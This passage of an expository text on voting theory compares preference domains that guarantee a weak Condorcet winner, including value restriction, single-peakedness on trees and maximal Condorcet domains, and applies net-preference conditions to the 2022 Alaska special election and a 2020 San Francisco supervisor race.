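This inclusion also helps show that the worst-restricted profiles are exactly those that remain single-peaked on some tree whichever alternatives we delete, which Elkind and colleagues suggest studying. If a profile has this property and we delete all but any three alternatives, the remaining tree is a line and nobody ranks its middle alternative last, so the profile is worst-restricted. Conversely, a worst-restricted profile stays worst-restricted after any deletion, so it remains single-peaked on some tree.

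### The routes into value restriction

Every single-crossing profile is also single-crossing on a tree, because a line is a tree. The tree domain is broader, since the votes acbd, abcd, abdc and bacd from the earlier example are single-crossing on a tree but not on a line.

Every profile that is single-crossing on a tree is value-restricted. Suppose that three voters on the tree rank some three alternatives as abc, bca and cab. The paths between these voters meet at one point, where there is a voter t, who may be one of the three. Voters who share a preference between two alternatives form a connected part of the tree, so t must agree with any two of the three voters whenever they agree with each other:

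- The voters with abc and cab prefer a to b, so t does too.
- The voters with abc and bca prefer b to c, so t does too.
- The voters with bca and cab prefer c to a, so t does too.

No ranking can contain all three preferences, so the three voters cannot exist. The profile contains no Condorcet profile and is value-restricted.

The same holds for the profiles that Dey studies, in which some voters are missing from the tree, because a value-restricted profile stays value-restricted when voters are deleted. The proof also works for median graphs, because any three points in such a graph also have a point t that lies on a shortest path between each pair of them.

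The other conditions reach value restriction through the stronger forms that exclude the same position in every triple. Single-caved profiles are best-restricted, single-peaked profiles are worst-restricted and group-separable profiles are medium-restricted. Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger (2015), in *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?*, use forbidden patterns found by Ballester and Haeringer to describe how far apart these conditions are. In each case, a single kind of disagreement between two voters accounts for the whole difference:

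- A worst-restricted profile is single-peaked unless two voters rank some three alternatives in opposite orders and both prefer a fourth alternative to the middle one.
- A best-restricted profile is single-caved unless two voters rank some three alternatives in opposite orders and both prefer the middle one to a fourth alternative.
- A medium-restricted profile is group-separable unless two voters rank some four alternatives as abcd and cadb, up to renaming.

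The votes adbc and cdba contain forbidden patterns for both single-peaked and single-caved preferences. The voters rank a, b and c in opposite orders, with b in the middle, and both prefer d to b, so the votes are not single-peaked. They also rank a, d and c in opposite orders, with d in the middle, and both place b below d, so the votes are not single-caved either.

### The full diagram

The table lists each direct inclusion, with a profile that belongs to the broader domain but not to the narrower one.

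| Narrower domain | Broader domain | Profile only in the broader domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Euclidean | Both single-peaked and single-crossing | bcdeaf, decbaf, defcba |
| Both single-peaked and single-crossing | Single-peaked | abcd, abdc, bacd, badc |
| Both single-peaked and single-crossing | Single-crossing | abc, cab, cba |
| Single-peaked | Worst-restricted | adbc, cdba |
| Single-caved | Best-restricted | adbc, cdba |
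| Group-separable | Medium-restricted | abcd, cadb |
| Single-crossing | Single-crossing on a tree | acbd, abcd, abdc, bacd |
| Single-crossing on a tree | Value-restricted | abcd, abdc, bacd, badc |
| Worst-restricted | Value-restricted | abc, cab, cba |
| Best-restricted | Value-restricted | abc, bac, bca, cba |
| Medium-restricted | Value-restricted | abc, bac, bca, cba |
| Worst-restricted | Single-peaked on a tree | xabc, xbca, xcab |

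All other inclusions among these domains follow by combining rows. For instance, 1-Euclidean profiles are value-restricted because they are single-peaked, single-peaked profiles are worst-restricted, and worst-restricted profiles are value-restricted. Together with the table, four profiles are enough to rule out any further inclusions:

- The votes abc, bac, bca and cba are 1-Euclidean, but neither best-restricted nor medium-restricted.
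- The votes abc, acb, cab and cba are single-caved and single-crossing, but neither medium-restricted nor single-peaked on any tree.
- The votes bac, bca, acb and cab are group-separable, but not best-restricted, single-peaked on any tree or single-crossing on any tree.
- The votes abcd, abdc, bacd and badc are single-peaked, single-caved and group-separable, but not single-crossing on any tree.

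Neither value restriction nor single-peakedness on a tree contains the other. The votes abc, cab and cba are value-restricted but not single-peaked on any tree. The votes xabc, xbca and xcab are single-peaked on a star but not value-restricted, because they contain the Condorcet profile on a, b and c. Every other domain in the table lies inside value restriction, so the proof that value-restricted profiles have a weak Condorcet winner covers them all. Single-peakedness on a tree needs a separate proof, which also covers worst-restricted and single-peaked profiles.

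Value restriction and single-peakedness on a tree also share some profiles that are not worst-restricted. For example, the votes xabc, xcab and xcba are single-peaked on a star with centre x. They are value-restricted because x is never last in any triple that contains it, and b is never first among a, b and c. They are not worst-restricted because a, b and c each come last once among those three.

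### Why there are two domains at the top

Value restriction is the largest hereditary domain that guarantees a weak Condorcet winner. In any larger hereditary domain, deleting voters and alternatives from some profile could leave a Condorcet profile, which has no weak Condorcet winner.

This argument can prove an inclusion without examining triples. For example, single-peaked preferences are hereditary, and the median voter theorem guarantees them a weak Condorcet winner, so every single-peaked profile must be value-restricted. The same reasoning works for single-crossing preferences, using the representative voter theorem, and for group-separable preferences, using the procedure that discards one group at each split.

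A domain contained in a hereditary domain need not be hereditary itself. Value restriction is hereditary, but single-crossing on a tree, which it contains, is not, because deleting a voter in the middle of the tree can destroy the property. A domain that is not hereditary can therefore lie entirely within value restriction, though some extend beyond it.

Every profile that is single-crossing on a tree is also value-restricted, which we can prove by copying voters. Clearwater and colleagues show that a profile remains single-crossing on some tree when we copy any of its voters. Deleting alternatives also preserves the property. If such a profile contained a Condorcet profile, we could delete all but the three alternatives involved. We could then copy the three voters equally often, until each group of identical copies outnumbered all the remaining voters together. Majorities would then prefer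 a to b, b to c and c to a, so there would be no weak Condorcet winner, which contradicts the guarantee.

If a domain guarantees a weak Condorcet winner, and its defining condition still holds after we copy voters or delete alternatives, then every profile in it is value-restricted. Single-peakedness on a tree still holds after we copy voters but may not after we delete an alternative, which is why it can include profiles that are not value-restricted.

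The two domains at the top therefore guarantee different things. Value restriction makes the strict majority relation transitive, and heredity extends this to every subset of the alternatives. Suppose a club appoints a weak Condorcet winner to one post, then votes again on the remaining candidates to fill a second. If the members' preferences are value-restricted, some candidate is unbeaten in the second vote too. If they are only single-peaked on a tree, every remaining candidate may be beaten. With the votes xabc, xbca and xcab, the club appoints x to the first post, but in the second vote a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

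Elkind and colleagues point out that when voters' preferences are single-peaked on a tree and the majority relation happens to be a complete ranking, that ranking is single-peaked on the same tree. This holds because a ranking is single-peaked on a tree exactly when it is single-peaked along every path, and majority voting preserves single-peakedness along a path.

When preferences are single-peaked on a known tree, however, the voters' favourites are enough to find the winner, which may not be true under value restriction. For example, the profiles abc, bac, cba and acb, bac, cab are both value-restricted and have the same three favourites, but b beats a and c by 2–1 each in the first, while a beats b and c by 2–1 each in the second.

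### Circles and other networks with loops

Some natural generalisations of these conditions lose the guarantee. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) describes an extension of single-peakedness from trees to any network. As on a tree, each voter's top k alternatives must be connected for every k. The paper credits the case of a circle to Dominik Peters and Martin Lackner, who studied it in 2020. Days of the week and hours of the day have this circular structure.

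Suppose three shops share a weekly delivery, and each wants it as soon as possible after its stock runs out. One shop ranks the days in order from Monday to Sunday. The other two start from Wednesday and Friday and continue round the week. Each shop's top k days are consecutive for every k, so the preferences are single-peaked on the circle. But each shop ranks every day except its favourite below the day before. Since the three favourites differ, every day loses to the day before by at least 2–1, and there is no weak Condorcet winner.

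This example works on any connected network that contains a loop. Three voters start at different points on the loop, rank all its alternatives in the same direction, and then rank the rest of the network moving outwards. Each alternative on the loop loses to the one before it, and each alternative off the loop loses to every alternative on it. Faliszewski and colleagues therefore note that single-peaked rankings on a network with a loop do not even form a weak Condorcet domain.

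Peters and Lackner proved that majorities can form any pattern when preferences are single-peaked on a circle. We can show this by adapting McGarvey's construction. Suppose the circle is a, c, b, d, e and back to a, and we want a to beat b. We add the votes cabde and edabc, both of which are single-peaked on the circle. The two voters agree that a is better than b and disagree on every other pair.

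For any other pair, one voter first ranks the alternatives that lie between the two on one side of the circle, then the pair, then those on the other side. The second voter reverses this ranking, except that the pair stays in the same order. According to Elkind and colleagues, Andrei Constantinescu and Roger Wattenhofer found in 2022 that majorities can also form any pattern when the voters, rather than the alternatives, are arranged on a circle and preferences are single-crossing.

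Circles also arise when people disagree about whether something is desirable. If the council plans a school on a long road, some residents may want it nearby and others as far away as possible. Joining the ends of the road makes a circle on which both kinds of preference are single-peaked. With sites a, b and c in that order, abc and bca are single-peaked on the road, and cab is single-caved. These three votes form the Condorcet profile, so a mixture of the two kinds of preference does not guarantee a weak Condorcet winner, even though each kind does on its own.

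### Groups of similar alternatives

A looser version of single-peakedness lets a group of similar alternatives share a place on the line. Every voter must rank the members of a group next to each other, in any order, and the profile must be single-peaked when we treat each group as one alternative. Bredereck and colleagues describe a measure called the single-peaked width, which depends on how large the groups have to be. Dey notes that a bound on the width does not guarantee a Condorcet winner.

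With groups of two, the profile is still value-restricted. Three alternatives from different groups cannot form a Condorcet profile, because the profile of groups would then contain one too. If two of the three alternatives belong to the same group, the third is never ranked between them, so it never comes second among the three. Groups of three can break value restriction, because the three alternatives of a Condorcet profile can form a single group.

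### More than one dimension

Preferences based on distance in a plane also allow the Condorcet profile, as the earlier equilateral triangle example shows. Anna Bogomolnaia and Jean-François Laslier showed in 2007 that any profile with n voters can be represented this way in n dimensions.

Their construction gives each voter a separate axis. An alternative that voter i ranks in place r has coordinate −r on i's axis, and voter i stands at a large positive number M on that axis and at 0 on all the others. The squared distance from voter i to an alternative is then M² + 2Mr plus the sum of the squares of the alternative's places in all the voters' rankings. If M is large enough, differences in 2Mr outweigh differences in that sum, so each voter is nearer to the alternatives he or she ranks higher.

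We can also generalise single-peakedness by using two lines instead of one. If an alternative lies between two others on both lines, no voter may rank it below both of them. With up to four alternatives, we can choose the lines so that this condition excludes no rankings. For example, if the lines are abcd and badc, no alternative lies between two others on both, so voters may rank the four in any order and can form a Condorcet profile.

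With five alternatives, some alternative always lies between two others on both lines, so the condition excludes some rankings. Elkind and colleagues prove that d lines allow every profile with up to 2^(2^(d−1)) alternatives, and that this is the maximum. For three lines, the maximum is sixteen alternatives.

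## How many rankings the most general domains still exclude

Value restriction and single-peakedness on a tree cover all the narrower conditions, but with more than four alternatives, both exclude most rankings. With m alternatives, there are m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 possible rankings. One way to measure how much a condition allows is to find the largest set of rankings from which voters may choose freely without violating it.

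### The largest sets without a Condorcet profile

The rankings in a single-crossing set can be placed along a line so that each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of alternatives changes order at most once. Neighbouring rankings differ on at least one pair, so the set has at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 rankings. The same limit applies to 1-Euclidean preferences.

Single-peakedness on a known line allows 2^(m−1) rankings, because the lowest-ranked alternative must be one of the two ends of the line, the second-lowest must be one of the two ends of what remains, and so on, which makes m − 1 choices between two options. Group-separable preferences have the same maximum, because m − 1 splits each allow two orders. Arkadii Slinko proved in 2019 that every worst-restricted set that cannot be enlarged also has exactly 2^(m−1) rankings.

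A Condorcet domain can be somewhat larger. The table compares the maximum sizes, and its last column gives the largest Condorcet domain as a share of all rankings.

| Alternatives | All rankings | Single-crossing | Single-peaked on a line | Condorcet domain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 24 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 38% |
| 5 | 120 | 11 | 16 | 20 | 17% |
| 6 | 720 | 16 | 32 | 45 | 6.3% |
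| 7 | 5,040 | 22 | 64 | 100 | 2.0% |
| 8 | 40,320 | 29 | 128 | 224 | 0.56% |

The maximum sizes of Condorcet domains on seven and eight alternatives were established recently. In 2022, Elkind and colleagues could give only lower bounds, 100 for seven alternatives and 222 for eight. A complete computer enumeration has since confirmed that 100 is the maximum for seven, and Puppe and Slinko report that Charles Leedham-Green, Klas Markström and Søren Riis found the maximum of 224 for eight.

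In 1978, R. C. Johnson conjectured that no Condorcet domain on m alternatives could have more than 2^(m−1) rankings. According to *An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains* (Zhou and Markström, 2025), Johnson and James Abello disproved this six years later, but their domains exceeded the limit only by a constant. John Craven, who did not know of this work, made the same conjecture in 1992, and Peter Fishburn responded with a counterexample on five alternatives.

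Fishburn then generalised the counterexample into what he called the alternating scheme. Number the alternatives from 1 to m. In every triple, the alternative with the middle number must never come last if its number is even, and never come first if its number is odd. For four alternatives a, b, c and d, numbered in that order, this gives four rules:

- Among a, b and c, and among a, b and d, b never comes last.
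- Among a, c and d, and among b, c and d, c never comes first.

Nine rankings satisfy these rules, one more than single-peakedness allows. Six of them place b above a and d above c: badc, bdac, bdca, dbac, dbca and dcba. The other three are abcd, abdc and bacd. The size of Fishburn's domains grows on the order of m × 2^m. They are the largest Condorcet domains for up to seven alternatives, but for eight the scheme gives 222 rankings, two fewer than the maximum.

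### Growth rates

Fishburn's replacement scheme combines two Condorcet domains, one on k alternatives and one on l alternatives. The new domain consists of all rankings formed by taking a ranking from the first domain and replacing one fixed alternative with a ranking from the second, kept together as a block. It has k + l − 1 alternatives, and its size is the product of the two original sizes.

The resulting domain is again value-restricted. As with the earlier groups of similar alternatives, if a triple has two members in the block, the third alternative is never ranked between them. Any other triple inherits its restriction from one of the two original domains.

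Repeating this with copies of the same domain, which has f rankings on k alternatives, adds k − 1 alternatives and multiplies the size by f each time. The maximum size therefore grows by a factor of at least f^(1/(k−1)) per alternative. Fishburn's nine rankings on four alternatives give 9^(1/3), or about 2.08, which exceeds the factor of 2 for single-peaked preferences.

The best lower bound uses a domain on 20 alternatives from *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (2026). Karpov, Markström and colleagues noticed that, for four to seven alternatives, deleting a suitable alternative from a largest domain leaves a largest domain on the rest. Their program works in the opposite direction, combining two copies of a large domain that share all but one alternative each. It keeps the restrictions of both copies, so only the triples containing both unshared alternatives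 still need a restriction. The program then searches for the restrictions on those triples that leave the most rankings.

The program found a Condorcet domain of 3,155,366 rankings on 20 alternatives, compared with 2,115,186 from Fishburn's alternating scheme. On nine alternatives, it found a domain of 492 rankings, four more than Fishburn's. Because the search does not examine every domain, larger ones may exist for nine or more alternatives. Since 3,155,366^(1/19) is about 2.198139, the maximum size of a Condorcet domain on m alternatives grows at least on the order of 2.198139^m. The previous bound was 2.1973^m.

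The largest Condorcet domain's share of all m! rankings falls towards zero as m grows, which can be shown by dividing the alternatives into groups. Suppose there are 24 alternatives in three groups of eight. Each group can be ordered in 40,320 ways, but at most 224 of these, or 1 in 180, can appear in a given Condorcet domain. A random ranking orders the three groups independently, so the domain contains at most one ranking in 180³, or about one in 5.8 million.

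Ran Raz proved in 2000 that the maximum is at most of the order of c^m for some constant c, which is a much stronger limit. The proof does not give a value for c, but m! eventually outgrows c^m for any c, because each new alternative multiplies m! by a larger number than the last. The largest known domain on 20 alternatives contains only about one in 770 billion of the possible rankings.

A domain's size is also an imperfect measure of how much freedom it gives voters. In the domain of 224 rankings, only four of the eight alternatives ever come first, and only four come last. In the record domains on 20 alternatives, at most six ever come first. A single-peaked domain is far smaller, but any alternative can come first.

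### Counting the rankings on a tree

Raz's limit does not apply to single-peakedness on a tree, because that domain allows Condorcet profiles. The number of rankings it permits depends on the shape of the tree.

Fix a voter's favourite, r, and regard it as the root. The subtree of an alternative consists of that alternative and everything that lies beyond it as seen from r. A ranking is single-peaked with favourite r exactly when every alternative comes first in its own subtree. In a random ranking, an alternative whose subtree has s members comes first in it with probability 1/s. These events are independent, because knowing which alternative comes first in a subtree reveals nothing about the order within the branches below it. So the number of rankings with favourite r is m! divided by the product of all the subtree sizes, and the total for the tree is

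sum over all roots r of m! / (product of the subtree sizes when r is the root).

Suppose the favourite is in position k on a line. Its subtree has m members, the subtrees on its left have k − 1, k − 2, …, 1 members, and those on its right have m − k, m − k − 1, …, 1. The number of rankings is therefore (m − 1)! / ((k − 1)! (m − k)!), the number of ways to choose k − 1 objects from m − 1. Summing over all k gives 2^(m−1), as before.

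On a star with m alternatives, m!/m = (m − 1)! single-peaked rankings put the centre first. If a given leaf is first, its subtree has m members and the centre's has m − 1, so there are m!/(m(m − 1)) = (m − 2)! rankings. The m − 1 leaves together contribute another (m − 1)!, so the total is 2(m − 1)!, or 2/m of all rankings.

Most trees lie between these two cases. The earlier seven-site example had d in the middle, c and e on either side, and two leaves attached to each of c and e.

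| Favourite | Subtree sizes above 1 | Rankings for each such favourite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 7, 3, 3 | 80 | 80 |
| c or e | 7, 4, 3 | 60 | 120 |
| a, b, f or g | 7, 6, 4, 3 | 10 | 40 |

This tree allows 240 of the 5,040 rankings of seven alternatives. A line allows 64, the largest Condorcet domain contains 100, and a star allows 1,440. With six alternatives, the six different trees allow 32, 60, 72, 112, 132 and 240 rankings. Every tree except the line, which allows 32, allows more than the 45 rankings in the largest Condorcet domain.

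### How close a random ranking comes

Two domains of the same size can differ in outer diversity, which measures how well a domain covers the range of possible opinions. One may consist of very similar rankings, while the other is spread out enough that any voter can find a permitted ranking close to their own.

The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of alternatives that they order differently. The outer diversity of a domain is based on the distance from each possible ranking to the nearest ranking in the domain, averaged over all possible rankings. Dividing this average by the number of pairs, which is m(m − 1)/2 for m alternatives, and subtracting twice the result from 1 gives the outer diversity. The domain of all rankings scores 1. A domain with a single ranking scores 0, because a random ranking disagrees with it on half of the pairs on average.

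For example, single-peakedness on a line with three alternatives excludes two of the six rankings, and each is one swap away from a permitted ranking. The average distance from the six rankings to the domain is 2/6, and dividing by the three pairs of alternatives gives 1/9. The outer diversity is therefore 7/9.

Faliszewski and colleagues computed this measure for all 256,895 maximal Condorcet domains on six alternatives, counting domains that differ only in the names of the alternatives as one. A domain's size is a poor guide to its score. Fishburn's domain has 45 rankings and scores 0.538, while a group-separable domain with only 32 rankings has the highest score, 0.649. The average is 0.495.

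Their paper also examines what happens as the number of alternatives grows.

| Domain | Largest number of rankings | Limit of outer diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Single-crossing | m(m − 1)/2 + 1 | 0 |
| Single-peaked on a line | 2^(m−1) | Apparently 0, but unproved |
| Group-separable, balanced | 2^(m−1) | 0 |
| Group-separable, caterpillar | 2^(m−1) | 1/2 |
| Single-peaked on a star | 2(m − 1)! | 1 |

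The result for single-crossing domains follows from their small size. With many alternatives, almost every ranking disagrees with any fixed ranking on close to half of the pairs, and the share of rankings that are noticeably closer falls exponentially with m. A single-crossing domain contains so few rankings that almost every ranking still disagrees with each of them on close to half of the pairs. The same is true of any family of domains whose size grows only like a power of m. One such family is preferences based on distance in a plane, which do not guarantee a weak Condorcet winner, so a domain can exclude nearly all rankings and still allow cycles.

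The two group-separable domains have equally many rankings, but their outer diversity tends to very different limits. In a caterpillar, every split separates a single alternative from the rest. Each voter puts the first such alternative at the top or bottom, then the next at the top or bottom of what remains, and so on. Starting from a random ranking, we can move each alternative in turn to whichever end is nearer. With q alternatives remaining, a move takes about q/4 swaps on average, so the total is about m²/8. Since there are about m²/2 pairs, the average distance is a quarter of the maximum, and outer diversity tends to 1 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/2.

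In a balanced domain, each split divides the alternatives into two groups as equal in size as possible. A random ranking usually mixes two large groups so thoroughly that placing either one on top reverses almost half of the pairs between them. Choosing the better of the two orders therefore barely reduces the share of reversed pairs, and outer diversity tends to 0.

Faliszewski and colleagues found that the caterpillar is the most diverse group-separable domain for every number of alternatives up to 100. They suspect, but have not proved, that it is the most diverse of all Condorcet domains. If they are right, no large Condorcet domain can score much above 1/2.

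### What the star's high score conceals

The star easily exceeds this level. The centre must come first or second, so a ranking with the centre in position i ≥ 3 is i − 2 swaps away from the nearest permitted ranking. It takes i − 2 swaps to move the centre into second place because each swap can move it up by at most one place.

In a random ranking, every position of the centre is equally likely. The average distance is therefore

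(1 + 2 + … + (m − 2)) / m = (m − 1)(m − 2) / (2m).

Dividing by m(m − 1)/2 gives (m − 2)/m², and the outer diversity is

1 − 2(m − 2)/m² = 1 − 2/m + 4/m².

Here m is the number of alternatives, including the centre. The score is 0.84 for ten alternatives and 0.98 for a hundred, although the star allows only 20% and 2% of all rankings, respectively.

The score is high because moving one alternative affects at most m − 2 of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs. But the restriction concerns the pairs that matter most for the result. Every voter must rank the centre first or second, however many other alternatives there are, so the centre is unbeaten unless a majority ranks the same other alternative first.

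Every voter must also meet the requirement. If ten voters rank ten alternatives at random, each has a 20% chance of placing a given alternative in the top two, so the chance that all ten do is about one in ten million. Even a domain that is close to almost every ranking can therefore exclude almost all random profiles.

### Random electorates

A profile can satisfy value restriction by chance, even if no restriction was agreed in advance, so we can also ask how often this happens. Suppose each of n voters independently picks one of the six rankings of three alternatives with equal probability.

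The profile is value-restricted exactly when at least one ranking is missing from each of the two cycles, (abc, bca, cab) and (acb, bac, cba). A particular set of j rankings is missing with probability ((6 − j)/6)^n. There are nine ways to choose one ranking from each cycle, so a first estimate of the probability that the profile is value-restricted is 9(4/6)^n.

This counts some profiles more than once, namely those in which further rankings are missing. The standard correction, called inclusion–exclusion, considers every choice of at least one ranking from each cycle. It adds the choices with an even total number of rankings and subtracts those with an odd total:

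- Two rankings: one from each cycle, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 choices to add.
- Three rankings: one from one cycle and two from the other, which gives 9 + 9 = 18 choices to subtract.
- Four rankings: two from each cycle, or one from one and all three from the other, which gives 9 + 3 + 3 = 15 choices to add.
- Five rankings: all three from one cycle and two from the other, which gives 3 + 3 = 6 choices to subtract.

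All six rankings cannot be missing, so the chance of value restriction is

9(2/3)^n − 18(1/2)^n + 15(1/3)^n − 6(1/6)^n.

The next table compares this with the chance that the profile is single-peaked on some tree and the chance that it has a Condorcet winner.

| Voters | Value-restricted | Single-peaked on some tree | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.944 | 0.778 | 0.944 |
| 5 | 0.684 | 0.383 | 0.931 |
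| 11 | 0.095 | 0.035 | 0.920 |
| 25 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.916 |

With three voters, the first and last columns agree because the only profiles without a Condorcet winner are the Condorcet profiles. With more voters, the chance of value restriction soon becomes negligible, while the chance of a Condorcet winner hardly changes. With 11 voters, only about one in ten random profiles that have a Condorcet winner is value-restricted.

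In very large electorates, the chance of a Condorcet winner approaches 0.912. To be the winner, a must beat both b and c. A voter who ranks a first supports it in both contests, one who ranks it last opposes it in both, and one who ranks it in the middle supports it in only one. A voter's choices in the two contests therefore agree in four of the six rankings and differ in two, so their correlation is 4/6 − 2/6 = 1/3. For many voters, a's margins over b and c approximately follow a joint normal distribution with this correlation, and the chance that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 0.304. Each of the three alternatives has this chance, and at most one can win, so the total is about 0.912.

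Adding alternatives makes value restriction even less likely. A random voter orders two separate triples independently, so with six alternatives and 11 voters the chance is at most 0.095², or less than 1%. The chance of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly and is still 0.84 with four alternatives and 11 voters.

The calculation shows that value restriction can fail in most profiles even when nearly all of them have a Condorcet winner. Value restriction depends only on which rankings occur, and adding a voter never removes a ranking, so extra voters can break the restriction but not restore it. Real voters do not choose rankings at random, however, and their shared opinions make structured profiles more likely.

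### When every alternative is someone's last choice

A profile with three or more alternatives cannot be single-peaked on a tree if each alternative comes last for some voter. Any alternative that some voter ranks last must be a leaf, a fact that Trick's algorithm relies on, so every alternative would have to be a leaf. But three or more alternatives with only one neighbour each cannot form a connected tree.

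With three alternatives, every tree is a line, so a profile is single-peaked on some tree exactly when at least one alternative is never ranked last. The probability of this is 3(2/3)^n − 3(1/3)^n, which gives the third column of the table.

With more alternatives, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it is hard to meet in a large electorate. Suppose 100 voters independently rank ten alternatives at random. The chance that a given alternative is nobody's last choice is 0.9^100, so the chance that this holds for at least one of the ten is less than 0.03%. Even if most voters consider the centre of a star a good compromise, a single voter who ranks it last rules out that star. If every leaf is also someone's last choice, no other tree fits either.

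Value restriction can still hold in such cases, as it does for the earlier votes abc, cab and cba. It fails if all three rankings of one cycle occur on even one triple, which becomes hard to avoid when there are many triples.

### Policies with more than one dimension

There are infinitely many triples when the alternatives are all the points of a continuous space, such as every possible way to divide a budget. In *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, Kramer (1973) concluded that the known conditions can hold there only if voters' tastes hardly differ, and that in most cases they probably require almost complete unanimity.

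The result concerns spaces with two or more dimensions in which voters have smooth preferences. A voter's gradient at a policy x is the direction in which a small change brings that voter the greatest improvement. *A Remark on Similarity Conditions* (1975) states the result precisely. If three voters have gradients at a single point x such that no two lie along the same line and none is a combination of the other two with positive weights, then every condition that works by excluding rankings must fail.

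In two dimensions, this means that the three gradients surround x, so that whichever way policy moves, at least one voter objects. Suppose a council decides how much to spend on schools and roads. Starting from the current budget, voter 1 wants more money for schools, voter 2 wants more for roads, and voter 3 wants lower total spending. Consider three small changes, in millions of euros:

| Proposal | Schools | Roads | Total |
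|---|---|---|---|
| a | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| c | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Voter 1 compares the amounts for schools and has the ranking abc. Voter 2 compares the amounts for roads and has bca. Voter 3 prefers the lowest total and has cab. These rankings form the Condorcet profile, which violates value restriction and the other two conditions of Sen and Pattanaik, limited agreement and extremal restriction.

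The example generalizes to any three gradients in a plane that surround x. We can stretch and tilt the plane until they point in the same directions as the gradients in the example, and the corresponding proposals again produce a cycle. The voters' preferences need not follow straight lines either, because the gradients determine how each voter ranks proposals that are close enough to x.

If voters prefer policies closer to their favourite, each voter's gradient points towards that favourite. When three voters' favourites form a triangle, their gradients at any point inside it point towards its three corners, which violates value restriction. Value restriction can therefore hold for the whole plane only if all the voters' favourites lie on one line, which effectively removes the second dimension.

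Kramer's argument is limited in two ways when applied to actual votes. It requires all nearby policies to be available, and a ballot with only a few proposals may contain no cyclic triple. The conditions also don't depend on how many voters hold each view. If 97 more voters join the council's three and share voter 1's preferences exactly, value restriction still fails, even though voter 1's favourite budget now beats every other by at least 98 votes to 2.

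## Weaker conditions and what real elections look like

Three voters who form a Condorcet profile violate value restriction, however many other voters agree. Suppose four of seven voters have the ranking abc, two have bca and one has cab. These three rankings form a Condorcet profile, but the four abc voters are a majority and decide every comparison. So a beats b by 5–2, b beats c by 6–1 and a beats c by 4–3. A condition that allows such profiles without allowing cycles has to consider how many voters have each ranking.

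### Opposite rankings cancel

A voter with the ranking abc and one with cba disagree on every pair, so together they do not affect any majority margin. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, therefore subtract from the number of voters with each ranking the number with its exact reverse. They call the difference the net preference for that ranking. Three alternatives have three pairs of opposite rankings, which give three numbers:

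- x is the number of abc voters minus the number of cba voters.
- y is the number of bca voters minus the number of acb voters.
- z is the number of cab voters minus the number of bac voters.

These numbers determine all the majority margins:

- The margin of a over b is x − y + z.
- The margin of b over c is x + y − z.
- The margin of c over a is −x + y + z.

In the seven-voter example, x = 4, y = 2 and z = 1, so the margins are 3, 5 and −1.

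Suppose the strict majority relation is not transitive, say because a beats b and b beats c but a does not beat c. The first two margins are positive, and the third, c's margin over a, is at least zero. The sum of any two margins is 2x, 2y or 2z, so x, y and z are all positive. Since no margin is negative, none of x, y and z exceeds the sum of the other two. Conversely, if x, y and z are all positive and none exceeds the sum of the other two, no margin is negative and at most one is zero, so the relation is not transitive. The same argument applies to failures in the other direction, with x, y and z all negative.

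The strict majority relation on three alternatives is therefore transitive exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- **Net value restriction:** x, y and z are neither all positive nor all negative. The rankings that outnumber their reverses then satisfy value restriction.
- **Net preference majority:** one of the three numbers, ignoring signs, is larger than the other two combined.

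With more than three alternatives, we apply the test to each triple, counting how voters order those three. If every triple passes, the strict majority relation is transitive and there is a weak Condorcet winner.

Feld and Grofman proved this theorem in 1986, but their proof omits the case in which two opposite rankings cancel exactly. Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman (2003), in *General concepts of value restriction and preference majority*, study both conditions for more general kinds of preference. They point out that net value restriction makes the strict majority relation transitive but not always the weak one. The earlier votes bac, bac, cba and cba are an example, with x = −2, y = 0 and z = −2.

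Every value-restricted profile satisfies net value restriction. If a ranking from the cycle (abc, bca, cab) is missing, one of the three numbers is zero or negative, and if a ranking from the other cycle is missing, one is zero or positive. The converse is false, because all six rankings can occur if enough of them cancel. The seven-voter example violates even net value restriction and passes only because 4 is greater than 2 + 1.

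### Cancellation in two American elections

In Alaska's August 2022 special election for its US House seat, the main candidates were the Republicans Nick Begich and Sarah Palin and the Democrat Mary Peltola. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) gives the number of ballots of each type. All six rankings of these candidates occur thousands of times, so the profile is far from value-restricted. In the table, opposite rankings are cancelled against each other.

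| More common ranking | Voters | Its reverse | Voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich, Palin, Peltola | 27,070 | Peltola, Palin, Begich | 4,647 | 22,423 |
| Begich, Peltola, Palin | 15,478 | Palin, Peltola, Begich | 3,659 | 11,819 |
| Peltola, Begich, Palin | 47,407 | Palin, Begich, Peltola | 34,078 | 13,329 |

None of the three remaining rankings puts Begich last. They are single-peaked on a line with Begich in the middle, so net value restriction holds.

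Another 56,232 voters named only one candidate. Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman (2002), in *A general concept of majority rule*, show how to convert such ballots into full rankings without changing any majority margin. A ballot that names only Begich counts as half a vote for each of the two rankings with Begich first. After this conversion, the same three rankings outnumber their reverses, by 16,187.5, 6,831.5 and 14,577. Begich therefore beats Palin by 37,596 votes and Peltola by 8,442, and Peltola beats Palin by 5,221. (The paper's text gives Begich 93,052 votes against Peltola, but its ballot counts add up to 87,888.)

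Begich was the Condorcet winner but lost the election. Alaska uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. Begich had the fewest and was eliminated first, and Peltola then defeated Palin.

San Francisco's 2020 election for District 7 supervisor shows the same pattern among the final three candidates, Engardio, Melgar and Nguyen. All six rankings occur, each on at least 2,251 ballots, and a fifth of the voters who ranked all three put Melgar last. After cancellation, the remaining rankings are Melgar–Nguyen–Engardio with 2,392 votes, Melgar–Engardio–Nguyen with 1,799 and Nguyen–Melgar–Engardio with 1,672. Melgar is never last in these rankings and beats both other candidates.

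### Electorates that are partly single-peaked

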